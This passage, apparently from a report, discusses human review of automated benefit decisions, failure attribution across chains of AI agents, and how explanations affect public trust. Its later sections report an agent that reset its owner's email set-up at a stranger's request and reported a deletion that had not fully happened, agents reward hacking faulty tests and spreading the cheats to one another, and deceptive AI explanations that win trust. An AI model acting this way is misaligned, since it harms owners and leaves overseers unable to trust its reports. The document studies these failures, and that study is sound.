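The authority found no human review, so it did not have to decide how much would be enough. *Automated decisions* (CNIL, 2026) refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". Having an employee click "confirm" would not have solved the problem, because under European guidelines at the time, companies could not escape the rule with a token gesture. The reviewer needed the authority and competence to change the decision and had to consider all the relevant data. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens later turned these requirements into practical questions about time, information, workload and fear of punishment.

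Suppose the software flags a driver for a needless detour, one of the signs of fraud that Uber's systems looked for. A reviewer who sees only the words "high fraud risk" cannot judge whether the flag is right. To review it meaningfully, she would need to see the route, check for road closures that day and ask the driver what happened. She would also need time to wait for his reply, and permission to clear him without having to defend herself to a manager who counts overrides. If she cleared a flag only when the software was obviously broken, the software would still in effect be making the decision.

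Low ratings require a different kind of review. The reviewer would have to read the comments behind the average, because passengers may mark a driver down for traffic, prices or his accent. She would also need a standard for how bad a driver must be before he loses his livelihood, or she would only be reapplying the software's threshold.

The timing of human review also matters. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said that a person should have looked at these decisions first. Uber's best reply is that when fraud is in progress, waiting for a reviewer could cost passengers money, and a brief block might limit the damage. That reply is weaker when the driver waits days for anyone to read his objection. It hardly applies to ratings, which build up over many trips and leave plenty of time for a person to review them before Uber acts.

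The ruling does not settle Marsh's case, because it concerned a company with no reviewers and did not establish how much review is enough when reviewers are hurried. An official opened Marsh's file and could have withheld approval, so the city can argue that a human made the decision. But if the official had ninety seconds, no date for the income figure and no way to contact Marsh, the city would struggle to call the review meaningful under the Dutch guidance.

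### When human review works

The best evidence for human review comes from a technical fault in a risk-scoring system in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there use the scores to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate, and for a time the system displayed some wrong ones. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) later compared these with the correct scores and found that workers had been less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault and some overrides needed a supervisor's approval.

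Unlike Marsh's official, the call workers could form a view of the risk without the score, because they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) found a similar pattern when they combined the results of 106 experiments. People working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone, but where people alone were better than the AI, the combination tended to improve on both. Review is therefore most promising when the reviewer knows or can find out something that the system cannot use.

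The knowledge a reviewer needs to correct an algorithm is often mundane. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of an algorithm that treats a very large sum as a sign of fraud when a person would see a misplaced comma. Another algorithm flags a warehouse worker as slow for clocking in late, and his manager notices that he had a dentist's appointment. To make these corrections, a reviewer must be able to see the context and have the power to act on it, but does not need to understand how the model works.

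The reviewer also needs to form her own judgement rather than defer to the score. One way to protect that judgement is to have her decide some cases before she sees the score, so that it cannot anchor her. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests this as a test of whether reviewers exercise any discretion, and also suggests mixing in random cases that the algorithm did not flag. A reviewer who knows that some of her files were chosen at random cannot assume that each one contains a problem.

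Management has to provide the other conditions for effective review. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, published a self-assessment list called *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). It includes a maximum workload per shift, two independent reviewers for decisions with serious effects, and regular measurement of overrides and detected errors. After a failure, the organisation should look for causes in the whole system instead of looking for a scapegoat. These measures are sensible, but the checklist gives no figures for how much each one improves error detection, so an organisation would still have to test its own arrangement.

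They also cost money, and automation was often meant to save money. If Marsh's office handles 400 proposed refusals a week, spending ninety seconds on each takes 10 hours of an official's time. Spending ten minutes on each, enough to open the source documents and perhaps telephone the claimant, takes about 67 hours, or nearly two full-time posts. A second reviewer would double that. To reserve the longer review for refusals that rest on a single uncertain figure, the office would first have to know which figures were uncertain.

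Some errors are easier to prevent than to catch. The office could stop the agent from entering any income figure more than three months old, or make it write to the claimant when a payslip is missing. The EDPS warns that oversight cannot substitute for sound design, and that a system which needs frequent correction should not be used until it is fixed. It also recommends that reviewers be able to halt the whole system, without reprisal, when they suspect a recurring fault. If an official found three outdated incomes in one morning and stopped the agent, she would also protect claimants whose files she had not reviewed.

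## Finding which step caused a failure in a chain of AI agents

When an official stops an agent because of a recurring fault, her colleagues have to work out what to repair before they restart it. If one agent did all the work and kept a log, they may find the bad step in minutes. But when several agents pass work to one another, the agent that produced the wrong result may only have repeated another's mistake. Computer scientists use the term "failure attribution" for the task of identifying the responsible agent and the decisive step from a record of the steps in a failed run.

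### A misread payslip

Suppose the benefits office now uses three agents. Leila Marsh claims again and sends a payslip showing £640 for two weeks' work. She earns £320 a week, which is below the £400 limit.

1. The reading agent records her income as £640 a week.
2. The checking agent, whose job is to compare the summary with the documents, opens the payslip and approves the summary.
3. The drafting agent, which receives only the approved summary, writes a refusal.

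Marsh sees only the letter, but the drafting agent is the easiest of the three to rule out as the cause of the failure, because a refusal was the correct response to the summary it received.

The other two agents both made what Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call a decisive error. To test a mistake, they imagine replacing it with a correct action, leaving the earlier steps alone and letting the later ones adjust. Let τ be the original run, τ′ the corrected one, and Z the outcome, which is 1 for failure and 0 for success. The mistake is decisive if

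Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

Marsh would have received her benefit if either the reading agent had recorded £320 or the checking agent had spotted the mismatch and sent the summary back. When a run contains several decisive errors, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest, which here is the reading agent's.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. Marsh's claim could still have been saved after step 1, because the checking agent was supposed to catch such errors. After step 2, no remaining agent had the payslip. By this rule, the checking agent caused the failure because it missed the last chance to correct the error.

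Both answers fit the record. The first-error rule finds where the false figure came from, and the last-missed-chance rule finds where the safeguard failed. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, avoids choosing between them by marking three separate moments: the decisive error, the point after which no recovery occurred, and the first visible sign of trouble. In Marsh's case, these are steps 1, 2 and 3.

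### Running the step again

The last-missed-chance rule becomes ambiguous if the checking agent always treats payslip totals as weekly pay, because that agent was supposed to catch the error but never would have. Chen and colleagues describe their principle in terms of what an agent is responsible for checking, which points to the checking agent. Under their formal definition, however, the answer depends on whether any feasible continuation of the run would have succeeded. If none would have, failure was already inevitable at step 1.

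An office can find out by experiment which situation it is in. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a method that freezes a run just before a given step, has the agent decide again many times, and counts how often the outcome changes. The method traces the failure to the latest step at which deciding again can still prevent it. If the checking agent caught the error in 14 of 20 reruns, the method would trace the failure to that agent's approval. If the checking agent never caught the error and the reading agent usually read such payslips correctly, it would trace the failure to the reading agent.

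This is useful for repairs but works less well for assigning blame, because a checker that can never do its job would never be at fault, though the person who gave it the job might be. A duty has to be achievable with the support available, as Porter and colleagues held about human roles.

Shah also offers a way to divide the responsibility, using the same Shapley value that split Ana Keller's credit score among its inputs. Suppose each agent would repeat its mistake in 30 per cent of reruns. If both decide again, Marsh is refused 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If one mistake stays fixed and only the other agent decides again, she is refused 30 per cent of the time, and if both mistakes stay fixed, always. Averaging over the two orders in which the mistakes can be fixed gives each agent

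½ × [(0.30 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.30)] = 0.455

The two shares add up to 0.91, the full rise from 9 to 100 per cent. In a simulated failure with the same total, Shah's software estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45. But the method needs many reruns, and Shah leaves out tools with real side effects. An office would have to make sure that its reruns did not post more letters to Marsh.

### How well language models find the culprit

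Reading such records by hand is slow, so researchers have used language models instead. Who&When, a dataset Zhang and colleagues built in 2025, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling them and were unsure of between 15 and 30 per cent of their own labels. The highest automated accuracy was 53.5 per cent for identifying the agent that caused the failure and 14.2 per cent for identifying the step.

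Those figures are now well out of date. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent OpenAI and Anthropic models on Who&When. The models found the right step in 43 to 52 per cent of the short records and 25 to 39 per cent of the long ones. The percentages for long records are all multiples of 1/28, so the test set was probably small.

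*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) improved results by changing the model's input. The software works backwards from the final result, following handoffs between agents and distinctive details that recur, such as the figure of 640 in Marsh's file. It then shows the model the linked steps in detail and the rest in outline. On the whole of Who&When, it identified the correct agent in up to 69.6 per cent of cases and the correct step in about 47 per cent. The model was also given the correct answer to each failed task, which an official investigating a complaint may not have.

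Finding the faulty step also depends on what the record contains. Who&When contains what each agent wrote but not the instructions and documents it received. In Marsh's case, such a record would consist of an income figure, an approval and a letter. A reader could not tell whether the checking agent missed the dates on the payslip or never received the payslip and so could not have corrected the error. Chen and colleagues judged that at least 21 per cent of the Who&When failures cannot be reliably attributed from outputs alone.

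The TraceElephant benchmark has 220 failures with complete records, including each agent's inputs. Given the full records and a description of the system, GPT-4o named the right agent in 65.9 per cent of cases and the right step in 30.3 per cent. Hiding the inputs reduced these figures to about 56 and 19 per cent, and hiding the system description as well reduced them to 54 and 17 per cent. A current model would presumably score higher, but no model can recover a document missing from the record.

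Rerunning parts of the system raised step accuracy only to 33.3 per cent. Chen and colleagues looked at just the next three steps after each correction, partly because many failures came from the design of the whole system, so correcting one step might not make the task succeed.

Early mistakes are especially easy to miss. In one of the three systems in TraceElephant, the model located 52 per cent of the faults in the last third of a run but only 8 per cent of those in the first third. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) offers a possible reason, based on 47 failed coding runs. At the decisive step, the agent was only reading in 81 per cent of the runs and making an edit in 6 per cent. Yet the judges placed 31 per cent of their labels on edits, where the wrong idea became visible in the code. Someone investigating Marsh's refusal could make the same mistake by examining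 only the letter.

A model's internal activity may also contain more information about the faulty step than its answer does. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the faulty step from this activity. For a small Qwen model, the probe identified 48 per cent of the faulty steps in short records, compared with 14 per cent for the best method of asking the model directly. They then strengthened the connection between the parts of the model that attended to the faulty step and the parts that produced the answer, which raised the model's own accuracy to 30 per cent.

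They call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, which learned from labelled examples while the prompted model had none. The probe may have picked up the labellers' habits, such as where in a run they usually place the fault. Still, the improvement in the model's own answers suggests some of the gap is real. The experiment covered only small open models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, so it cannot show how large the gap is in leading models.

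### One culprit or several

All these accuracy figures assume that each failure has one correct answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that many failures have several. For the paper's benchmark, MP-Bench, three experts independently read 289 records and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. All three agreed on only 16.2 per cent of the marked steps, and 56.1 per cent were marked by just one expert. Pairs of experts disagreed in up to about 60 per cent of cases.

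Experts disagree about which step caused a failure because, according to In and colleagues, they have different ideas of how the agents should have worked. An expert who expects an agent to search the web first will fault it for writing code, while another considers either approach acceptable. The researchers therefore rank the steps by how many experts marked them and score a model on how well it reproduces the ranking. Models did much better than chance on this test, and the researchers conclude that earlier benchmarks had made them look incapable by accepting only one answer. That conclusion goes too far, since a ranking score gives partial credit and cannot be compared with the percentage of steps a model gets exactly right.

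The annotators of TraceElephant, by contrast, agreed fairly well before any discussion. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give, was 0.72 on which agent caused the failure and 0.64 on which step caused it.

The annotators' different instructions help reconcile the two results. Chen and colleagues gave their annotators a shared definition and asked for a single step, whereas the MP-Bench experts could mark as many steps as they liked and had no guidance on what to look for. If an office told three clerks always to blame the last agent that could have stopped an error, they would probably agree about Marsh's refusal. Their agreement would show that the rule is clear, but not that it is the right rule. A mark from only one expert in three, meanwhile, might reflect a different but valid view or a mistake. To distinguish the two more reliably, In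 and colleagues could have corrected each marked step and checked whether the run then succeeded.

When records are long, people still disagree about which step caused a failure, even if they share a definition. For *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failures that averaged 156 steps and asked for the earliest decisive error that no agent later repaired. Two people labelling the same run chose the same role in 66.1 per cent of cases and the same step in 40.3 per cent. In 38.1 per cent of cases, their choices were more than 20 steps apart. The best method in the study found 24.1 per cent of the steps in the researchers' final labels, and Luo and colleagues later reached 23.6 per cent with a different model.

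Some failures may have no decisive step. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) calls these diffuse failures. In 30 of the 47 coding runs in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, the chance of success fell gradually over several steps, while the other 17 went wrong suddenly.

The choice of rule matters little for repairs, because Marsh's office can change the reading agent to handle fortnightly payslips and also make the checking agent compare dates. It matters more for blame, which falls on the people and companies behind the agents. Suppose a vendor supplied the reading agent and an integrator set up the checking agent. The vendor will prefer the last-missed-chance rule and the integrator the first-error rule, and each can cite a published benchmark that supports its choice.

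Marsh's case fits the view that a failure can have several valid attributions better than the view that every failure has a single true culprit. With a single culprit, one of these companies would be wrong and fuller records should eventually show which, but the facts here are already complete and undisputed, and the two rules still give different answers. If several attributions can be valid, naming one agent also means deciding what each agent ought to have done, and a tribunal cannot leave that decision to software.

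Courts once handled this problem with the common-law doctrine of last clear chance, which let a careless claimant recover full damages if the defendant had the final opportunity to avoid the accident. Most American states now divide the loss according to fault. An office can avoid some disputes by stating in its contracts what each agent must check, before anyone knows which company the rule will hurt.

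It should also treat a model's answer as a lead to investigate. At 65.9 per cent accuracy, the model would identify the wrong agent in about 102 of 300 wrong refusals. A contractor could lose its contract over such an error, which is far more serious than an engineer losing an afternoon to a bad lead.

### The agent that wiped its email

The three-agent example is simpler than real incidents because every relevant choice is a step in the record. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave OpenClaw agents their own email accounts and wide access to virtual computers, then invited twenty researchers to try to break them over a two-week period.

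One researcher, who did not own the agent she was writing to, asked it to keep a fictional password secret. It agreed, but then revealed that a secret existed, so she asked it to delete the email. The agent had no tool for deleting messages, and when she pressed it, it suggested resetting the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. She approved, and approved again when the agent asked a second time. It then wiped its local email set-up and reported that the secret was gone. Nobody had consulted the owner, who had to reinstall the software by hand. He also found the email still in the online mailbox, which the reset had not touched.

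Shapira and colleagues leave open who was at fault but list five candidates: the researcher who made the request, the agent, the owner who had not set up access controls, the developers who allowed the agent to run any command, and the company that trained the model.

Failure attribution would give only a partial answer. One could call the agent's promise to keep the secret the first error. The last missed chance to prevent the failure was probably the second request for confirmation, which would have been a good safeguard if the agent had sent it to the owner. But the missing access controls and the agent's ability to run any command were not steps in the run, so a method that must choose an agent and a step cannot select them, however much they contributed. The people who designed a system can therefore easily escape scrutiny.

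The formula also requires a definition of failure. The owner's complaint was that the email set-up was lost, while the researcher's was that the message survived. Different steps may be decisive for each, so someone has to choose which failure to trace before the search begins. An investigator who relied on the agent's own report would have recorded the deletion as a success.

The incident shows that a confirmation step can work as designed and still fail to protect anyone. Because the researchers were trying to cause trouble, it is not evidence of how often such incidents happen in ordinary use.

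### Cheating that spreads between agents

In the email incident, one agent carried out the harmful act. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) instead studied misconduct that many agents commit after seeing one another's work. Its 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer that the faulty test expected.

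When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94 per cent of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" went on to cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. All the agents used the same model and were under the same ban on cheating.

In the team experiment, a third of the agents cheated in the opening round, when the shared record was still empty and they had no earlier cheating to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record and no such sentence. Whoever wrote the sentence had described the checking procedure accurately and had not asked anyone to cheat.

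Neither attribution rule handles this well. Suppose three accepted cheats are in the record and a fourth agent cheats too. Correcting any one of the three leaves two visible, and for the main model in the study a single accepted cheat was enough to raise the cheating rate to 96 per cent. None of the earlier cheats is therefore decisive for the fourth, although together they made it very likely. The fourth agent's own submission is decisive for its own result, but identifying it does little to help the office understand why dozens of agents that seldom cheat alone were now cheating.

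Catching the cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came before the record marked the cheat as accepted. After the warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82 per cent when it was already marked as accepted.

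Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. Although nothing was marked as accepted, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. But on the next problem every agent in the networks followed the rule, so the cheating did not always last.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the rates may be very different in other kinds of work. They also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

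A benefits office could create similar conditions without noticing. Suppose its software marks a file as complete whenever the income field is filled in, and its agents can read one another's completed files. An agent that cannot find a payslip enters an old figure, the software accepts the file, and other agents read it and do the same. An investigator could trace each wrong refusal to the agent that entered the old figure and replace that agent, but the practice could continue among the others.

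It is more useful to question whoever decided that a filled-in income field was enough. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see. The office could do this by comparing a sample of income figures with payslips before any other agent can read the files. When an accepted file turns out to be wrong, the office should also correct its label in the shared record. When Vaid added a note to the record saying that an audit had overturned the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96 to 68 per cent.

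## How explanations affect public trust and perceived legitimacy

Claimants decide whether to accept a result, appeal or stop trusting the office based on the letter they receive, since few will ever see an audit of the AI agents that handled their files. Whether they believe the office has the right to decide affects how willingly they cooperate.

### Procedural justice theory

In the 1970s John Thibaut and Laurens Walker staged mock disputes and found that people who lost were more satisfied if they had been able to present their side. The psychologist Tom Tyler applied the idea to real police and courts. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), based on interviews with 1,575 Chicago residents, he argued that people accept an unfavourable decision more readily when they think the authority reached it fairly. They judge fairness by whether they had a chance to be heard, whether the rules are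 consistent, and whether the authority treats them with respect and seems to mean well. Giving reasons helps because it shows people which rule the authority applied and suggests that someone considered their case.

Thibaut and Walker thought people value a say in decisions mainly because it helps them get a better result, while Tyler and Allan Lind put more weight on what people learn from fair treatment about their standing in the community. If Leila Marsh wants reasons mainly so that she can check them, an accurate explanation from software should serve her almost as well as one from an official. But if she wants the office to take her seriously, an automatic letter may satisfy her less, because nobody took the trouble to write it.

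Fair procedures seem to matter most to people who lose, as Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld found in a 1996 review of 45 studies. In an experiment by Ansems, Van den Bos and Mak (2023), participants who experienced a fair procedure trusted judges more and were less inclined to protest against the ruling. The effect on trust was weaker, and not statistically significant, among participants who largely blamed outside causes for the outcome. Marsh might react like these participants, because she filled in her form correctly and has good reason to think that something else went wrong.

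For automated decisions, the theory predicts that an explained refusal will seem fairer than an unexplained one, and that the explanation will matter more after a refusal than after an approval. A reason about the person's own case should also work better than a general statement, because it shows more attention to that person.

### An imagined court ruling

*People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release of 10 November 2026, describes the newest test, by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. The researchers asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants read how the AI worked, others read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received no explanation. Participants answered on seven-point scales.

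Confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional trust in the process rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The average intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with an explanation of how the AI worked, and 4.33 with an explanation of how it reached its recommendation.

A rise of 1.4 points is large on a scale that spans six points. But the explanations moved participants from distrust only to near neutrality. Even with an explanation, participants on average still leaned slightly towards appealing, and their emotional trust stayed below the midpoint of 4.

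The researchers attribute most of the gain in trust to feeling respected, which accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanation and trust. This fits the view that people care about their standing. The evidence for this role of respect is weaker than the evidence that explanations raise trust, because the researchers controlled the explanations people received but not whether they felt respected. Someone who already trusts a court may also describe it as respectful.

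Describing how the AI works in general reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as explaining its recommendation did. This is striking because a litigant cannot tell from a general description whether the system was right in her case.

### When the outcome outweighs the explanation

A German experiment suggests the opposite. In *AI Resource Allocation*, Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025) had 929 adults use what looked like a working AI system. Participants believed they were joining 40 other people. They entered their preferences, waited while a timer ran, and received an official notice. The system allocated tasks at work, working hours, allotment gardens and kindergarten places, and it gave each participant their preferred option in two of the four rounds.

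Before the notice, a third of participants saw an empty screen, a third read a short list of the factors the system considered, and the rest received a long technical account with a diagram of a neural network.

Getting the desired option greatly raised ratings of fairness, trust and acceptance. Explanations had no detectable overall effect, and Bayes factors favoured a model without an effect over a model with one by roughly 300 to one or more. Explanations also did not matter more to people who had not got the option they wanted, which contradicts a central prediction of procedural justice theory.

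The ratios may overstate the certainty. A Bayes factor depends on the range of effects that the analysis treats as plausible beforehand, and a very wide range favours finding no effect. Esch and colleagues kept their software's default settings.

People may describe their own reactions differently. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), participants in group decisions supported by AI said their willingness to abide by a result depended less on whether they agreed with it than on whether it seemed justified and transparent, though one admitted, "when it passed, great; when it fails, I question legitimacy". People may not know what influences their judgement, like the shoppers who never mentioned the position of the stockings, so the German ratings probably show the outcome's influence better than the interviews do.

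### Reasons about the person's own case

A larger experiment helps explain part of the conflict between the Dublin and German results. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed refusal letters to 4,250 people in Germany. The letters refused an asylum seeker's request to move closer to his sister, a mother's request for a daycare place for her daughter, and a student's application to a master's programme. Half of the participants saw letters signed by a person, and the other half saw unsigned letters stating that the decision was fully automated.

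Some letters gave only the result. Others added that the authority had followed "the applicable regulations", which gave the mother no usable information. Another version gave the general criteria. The most specific versions gave these criteria and either the cause of the refusal (the chosen daycare centres were full) or a counterfactual (the mother could have had a place if she had considered centres further away).

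Participants rated how fair the decision was and how fairly the applicant was treated, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows by how many points each addition changed the ratings, compared with a letter that gave no reason.

| Addition to the letter | Decision by a person | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reference to "the applicable regulations" | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| General criteria | 0.34 | 0.48 |
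| Criteria and a counterfactual | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| Criteria and the cause | 0.82 | 1.22 |

When the letter gave no reason, participants rated the automated decision 0.58 points less fair than the human one. When it gave the cause, the gap shrank to 0.17. Based on these figures, an automated refusal that gave its cause scored about 0.64 points higher than a human refusal with no reason, so giving a specific reason improved perceived fairness more than having a human make the decision.

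The short explanation in the study by Esch and colleagues resembled the general criteria in these letters, which had less than half the effect of a specific cause. Participants in that study also read the explanation before they knew the result. Each experienced both good and bad outcomes but only one kind of explanation, so they could easily compare outcomes and had no reason to notice a missing explanation. These differences do not fully explain the conflicting results, because a general account of the AI did raise trust in the Dublin study. Perhaps people want an account of the process more when a court has ruled against them than when they have missed out on an allotment, but nobody has tested both decisions in the same experiment.

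Older work supports the idea that comparing explanations affects how people judge them. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) presented refused loans, higher insurance premiums and similar decisions with four styles of explanation: feature attributions, counterfactuals, descriptions of a similar past customer, and statistics about people of the same age or sex. The style made little difference to perceived justice among 325 people who each saw only one, but it did matter among another 65 who could compare all four.

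A real applicant normally gets only one letter, so the choice between a feature attribution and a counterfactual may have little effect on how fair she finds the decision, though it strongly affects what she can do about it. Binns and colleagues also conducted 19 interviews, in which some people approved of refusals that told the applicant what to change. Others objected to any judgement based on what similar people had done, and no style of explanation can remove that objection if the model relies on such comparisons.

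Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023) compared explaining a decision with giving outsiders access to the algorithm. He described a refused visa and a suspected welfare fraud case to Dutch participants. Explaining the decision increased trust more than giving access did, and some of the added trust extended to the official involved. But the effects differed between the two cases, so a result about visas may not hold for a benefits office.

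### The human signature and the stakes

In the letters that Henning and Langenbach used, a signature was the only evidence of a human decision-maker. Participants did not learn how long the official had spent on the file or whether she could have changed the result, but the signature still made an unexplained refusal seem fairer. An office could get the same benefit by having an official sign letters about files she had hardly read, as may have happened with Marsh's file.

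Perceived legitimacy also depends on what the human seems to do. Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, asked 572 people about three ways of setting the EU's annual budget: politicians alone (the existing arrangement), AI alone, or politicians choosing among an AI system's proposals. Participants judged how far citizens could influence the decision, how well the process worked, and how good its results would be. They tended to see AI alone as illegitimate. They rated the mixed arrangement as highly as politicians alone on process and results, but considered politicians alone more democratic. Politicians in the mixed arrangement had a real choice, so the findings offer little support for systems in which officials merely confirm a score.

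Hearings and appeals can also make AI decisions seem fairer or more legitimate. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people considered a human judge fairer than an AI judge, but that a hearing and a more understandable decision narrowed the gap. In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (2022), Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman studied companies' algorithms and found that notices and impact assessments did not generally make decisions seem more legitimate. A chance to appeal made decisions with bad outcomes seem more legitimate, but this benefit largely disappeared if the algorithm used an arbitrary or morally dubious factor, such as the day of the week or race.

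The effect of the stakes is harder to isolate. *The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County* (Lin, Schwanke and colleagues, 2023) found that in 2021, 71 per cent of residents approved of public algorithms in transport but only 37 per cent in social services or criminal justice. The stakes may explain this gap, since a wrong decision about a child or a prison sentence is usually worse than a badly timed traffic light. But those decisions also require judgements about people, which may lower approval too. Esch and colleagues found that participants rated an AI system more favourably when they saw its task as mechanical.

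Higher stakes do not always make a reason more valuable. Henning and Langenbach found that giving a reason raised fairness ratings by 1.46 points for a decision about a daycare place, 0.96 for one about a master's programme and 0.63 for one about an asylum seeker's transfer, arguably the most serious of the three. The decision letters also differed in length and content, so the pattern may have nothing to do with the stakes.

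Some of the disagreement between studies comes from what researchers measure. In 2022, Christopher Starke and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of how people judge the fairness of algorithms. They found that researchers defined and measured fairness in many ways, and that almost all the research was done in Western democracies. Ratings of fairness and trust are also imperfect measures of legitimacy. Marsh could think her refusal unfair and still accept that the office is entitled to decide.

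### Empty and misleading explanations

One way to test whether a system deserves any trust it gains from explanations is to give people explanations that contain no information.

In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz tested whether a reason has to be informative to persuade people. A researcher asked people who were about to use a photocopier to let her go first. When she had five pages, 60 per cent agreed if she gave no reason, and 93 per cent agreed if she said she had to make copies, which they could have guessed. Giving a real reason, that she was in a hurry, did no better. When she had 20 pages, 24 per cent agreed whether she gave no reason or said she had to make copies, while 42 per cent agreed if she said she was in a hurry. The usual interpretation, which *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021)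 repeats, is that people pay little attention to reasons until something important depends on them.

The phrase "the applicable regulations" had a similar effect in the German letters. It raised perceived fairness almost half as much as a specific cause did when a human made the decision, and about a quarter as much when the decision was automated. These results may overstate how well empty reasons work on real applicants, because the participants read about serious refusals in stories and were not affected themselves. A mother who has lost a daycare place will probably read the letter more carefully than a stranger filling in a survey.

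In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), people used a model's inputs and their SHAP values to judge how large the model's error was. Some also read a written explanation of that prediction, while others unknowingly read one written for a different prediction. Neither text made their judgements detectably more accurate. Average confidence was 3.81 without a text, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. The increases are small, and the one for the wrong text narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the results provide no evidence that readers could tell a relevant explanation from an irrelevant one.

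Deceptive explanations can win trust that a model doesn't deserve. In *How do I fool you?* (2019), Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani showed 41 experts either a model that used race and gender or one of several explanations of it. The experts were unwilling to trust the model when they saw how it worked or when the explanation mentioned race and gender, but they trusted it when the explanation left those inputs out. This is a particularly clear case of undeserved trust because the study also measured what experts thought of the actual model.

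A language model can write any number of such explanations fluently. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) tested 1,192 people on news headlines. Deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, and they strengthened belief in false headlines more than an incorrect label without an explanation did. Participants found a deceptive explanation less credible when its reasoning did not support its conclusion. Noticing faulty reasoning offers little protection against a refusal letter with a false income figure, because the reasoning from the figure to the refusal may be valid.

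Ideally, an explanation would raise people's trust when the system is right and lower it when the system is wrong, which researchers call trust calibration. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) found that explanations did not improve calibration when people made predictions with AI advice. It also re-examined an earlier experiment in which explanations seemed to help, and found that they had made people more likely to accept both right and wrong advice. Overall results improved only because the AI was much better at the task than its users. The participants were using the system to make predictions about others. A person the system has judged may be better placed to spot an error, as Ana Keller was.

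Undeserved trust could also build up over time. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) argues that people sometimes trust because they cannot get an adequate explanation, and that if a language model's facile explanations win their trust, they may ask for fewer explanations in future. The argument is theoretical, but researchers could test it by following the same claimants through several decisions.

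Henning and Langenbach's participants clearly preferred specific reasons to empty ones, so the experiments do not show that people accept every explanation. But the participants could not check whether a reason was true, and a false reason can be as specific as a true one.

### Whether fewer appeals are a benefit

The Dublin researchers present a lower intention to appeal as a sign of greater trust. Fewer appeals would also save time and money for a court with a long backlog. A litigant who accepts a correct ruling avoids months of worry and perhaps legal fees, but one who accepts a mistaken ruling loses her chance to correct it. The averages in the press release do not distinguish between these two cases.

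Suppose Marsh's office sends 1,000 refusals, of which 50 are wrong, and the tribunal corrects every wrong refusal that reaches it. With a bare letter, 40 per cent of people appeal, whether or not their refusal is correct. The office then tries a friendly description of its AI system, which reduces the rate to 30 per cent in both groups. Finally, it tries a letter that states the income figure and its date. Appeals fall to 20 per cent among people with correct refusals but rise to 70 per cent among those with wrong ones, because many of them recognise the mistake.

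| Letter | Appeals | Wrong refusals corrected | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| Friendly description of the system | 300 | 15 | 5% |
| Income figure and its date | 225 | 35 | 16% |

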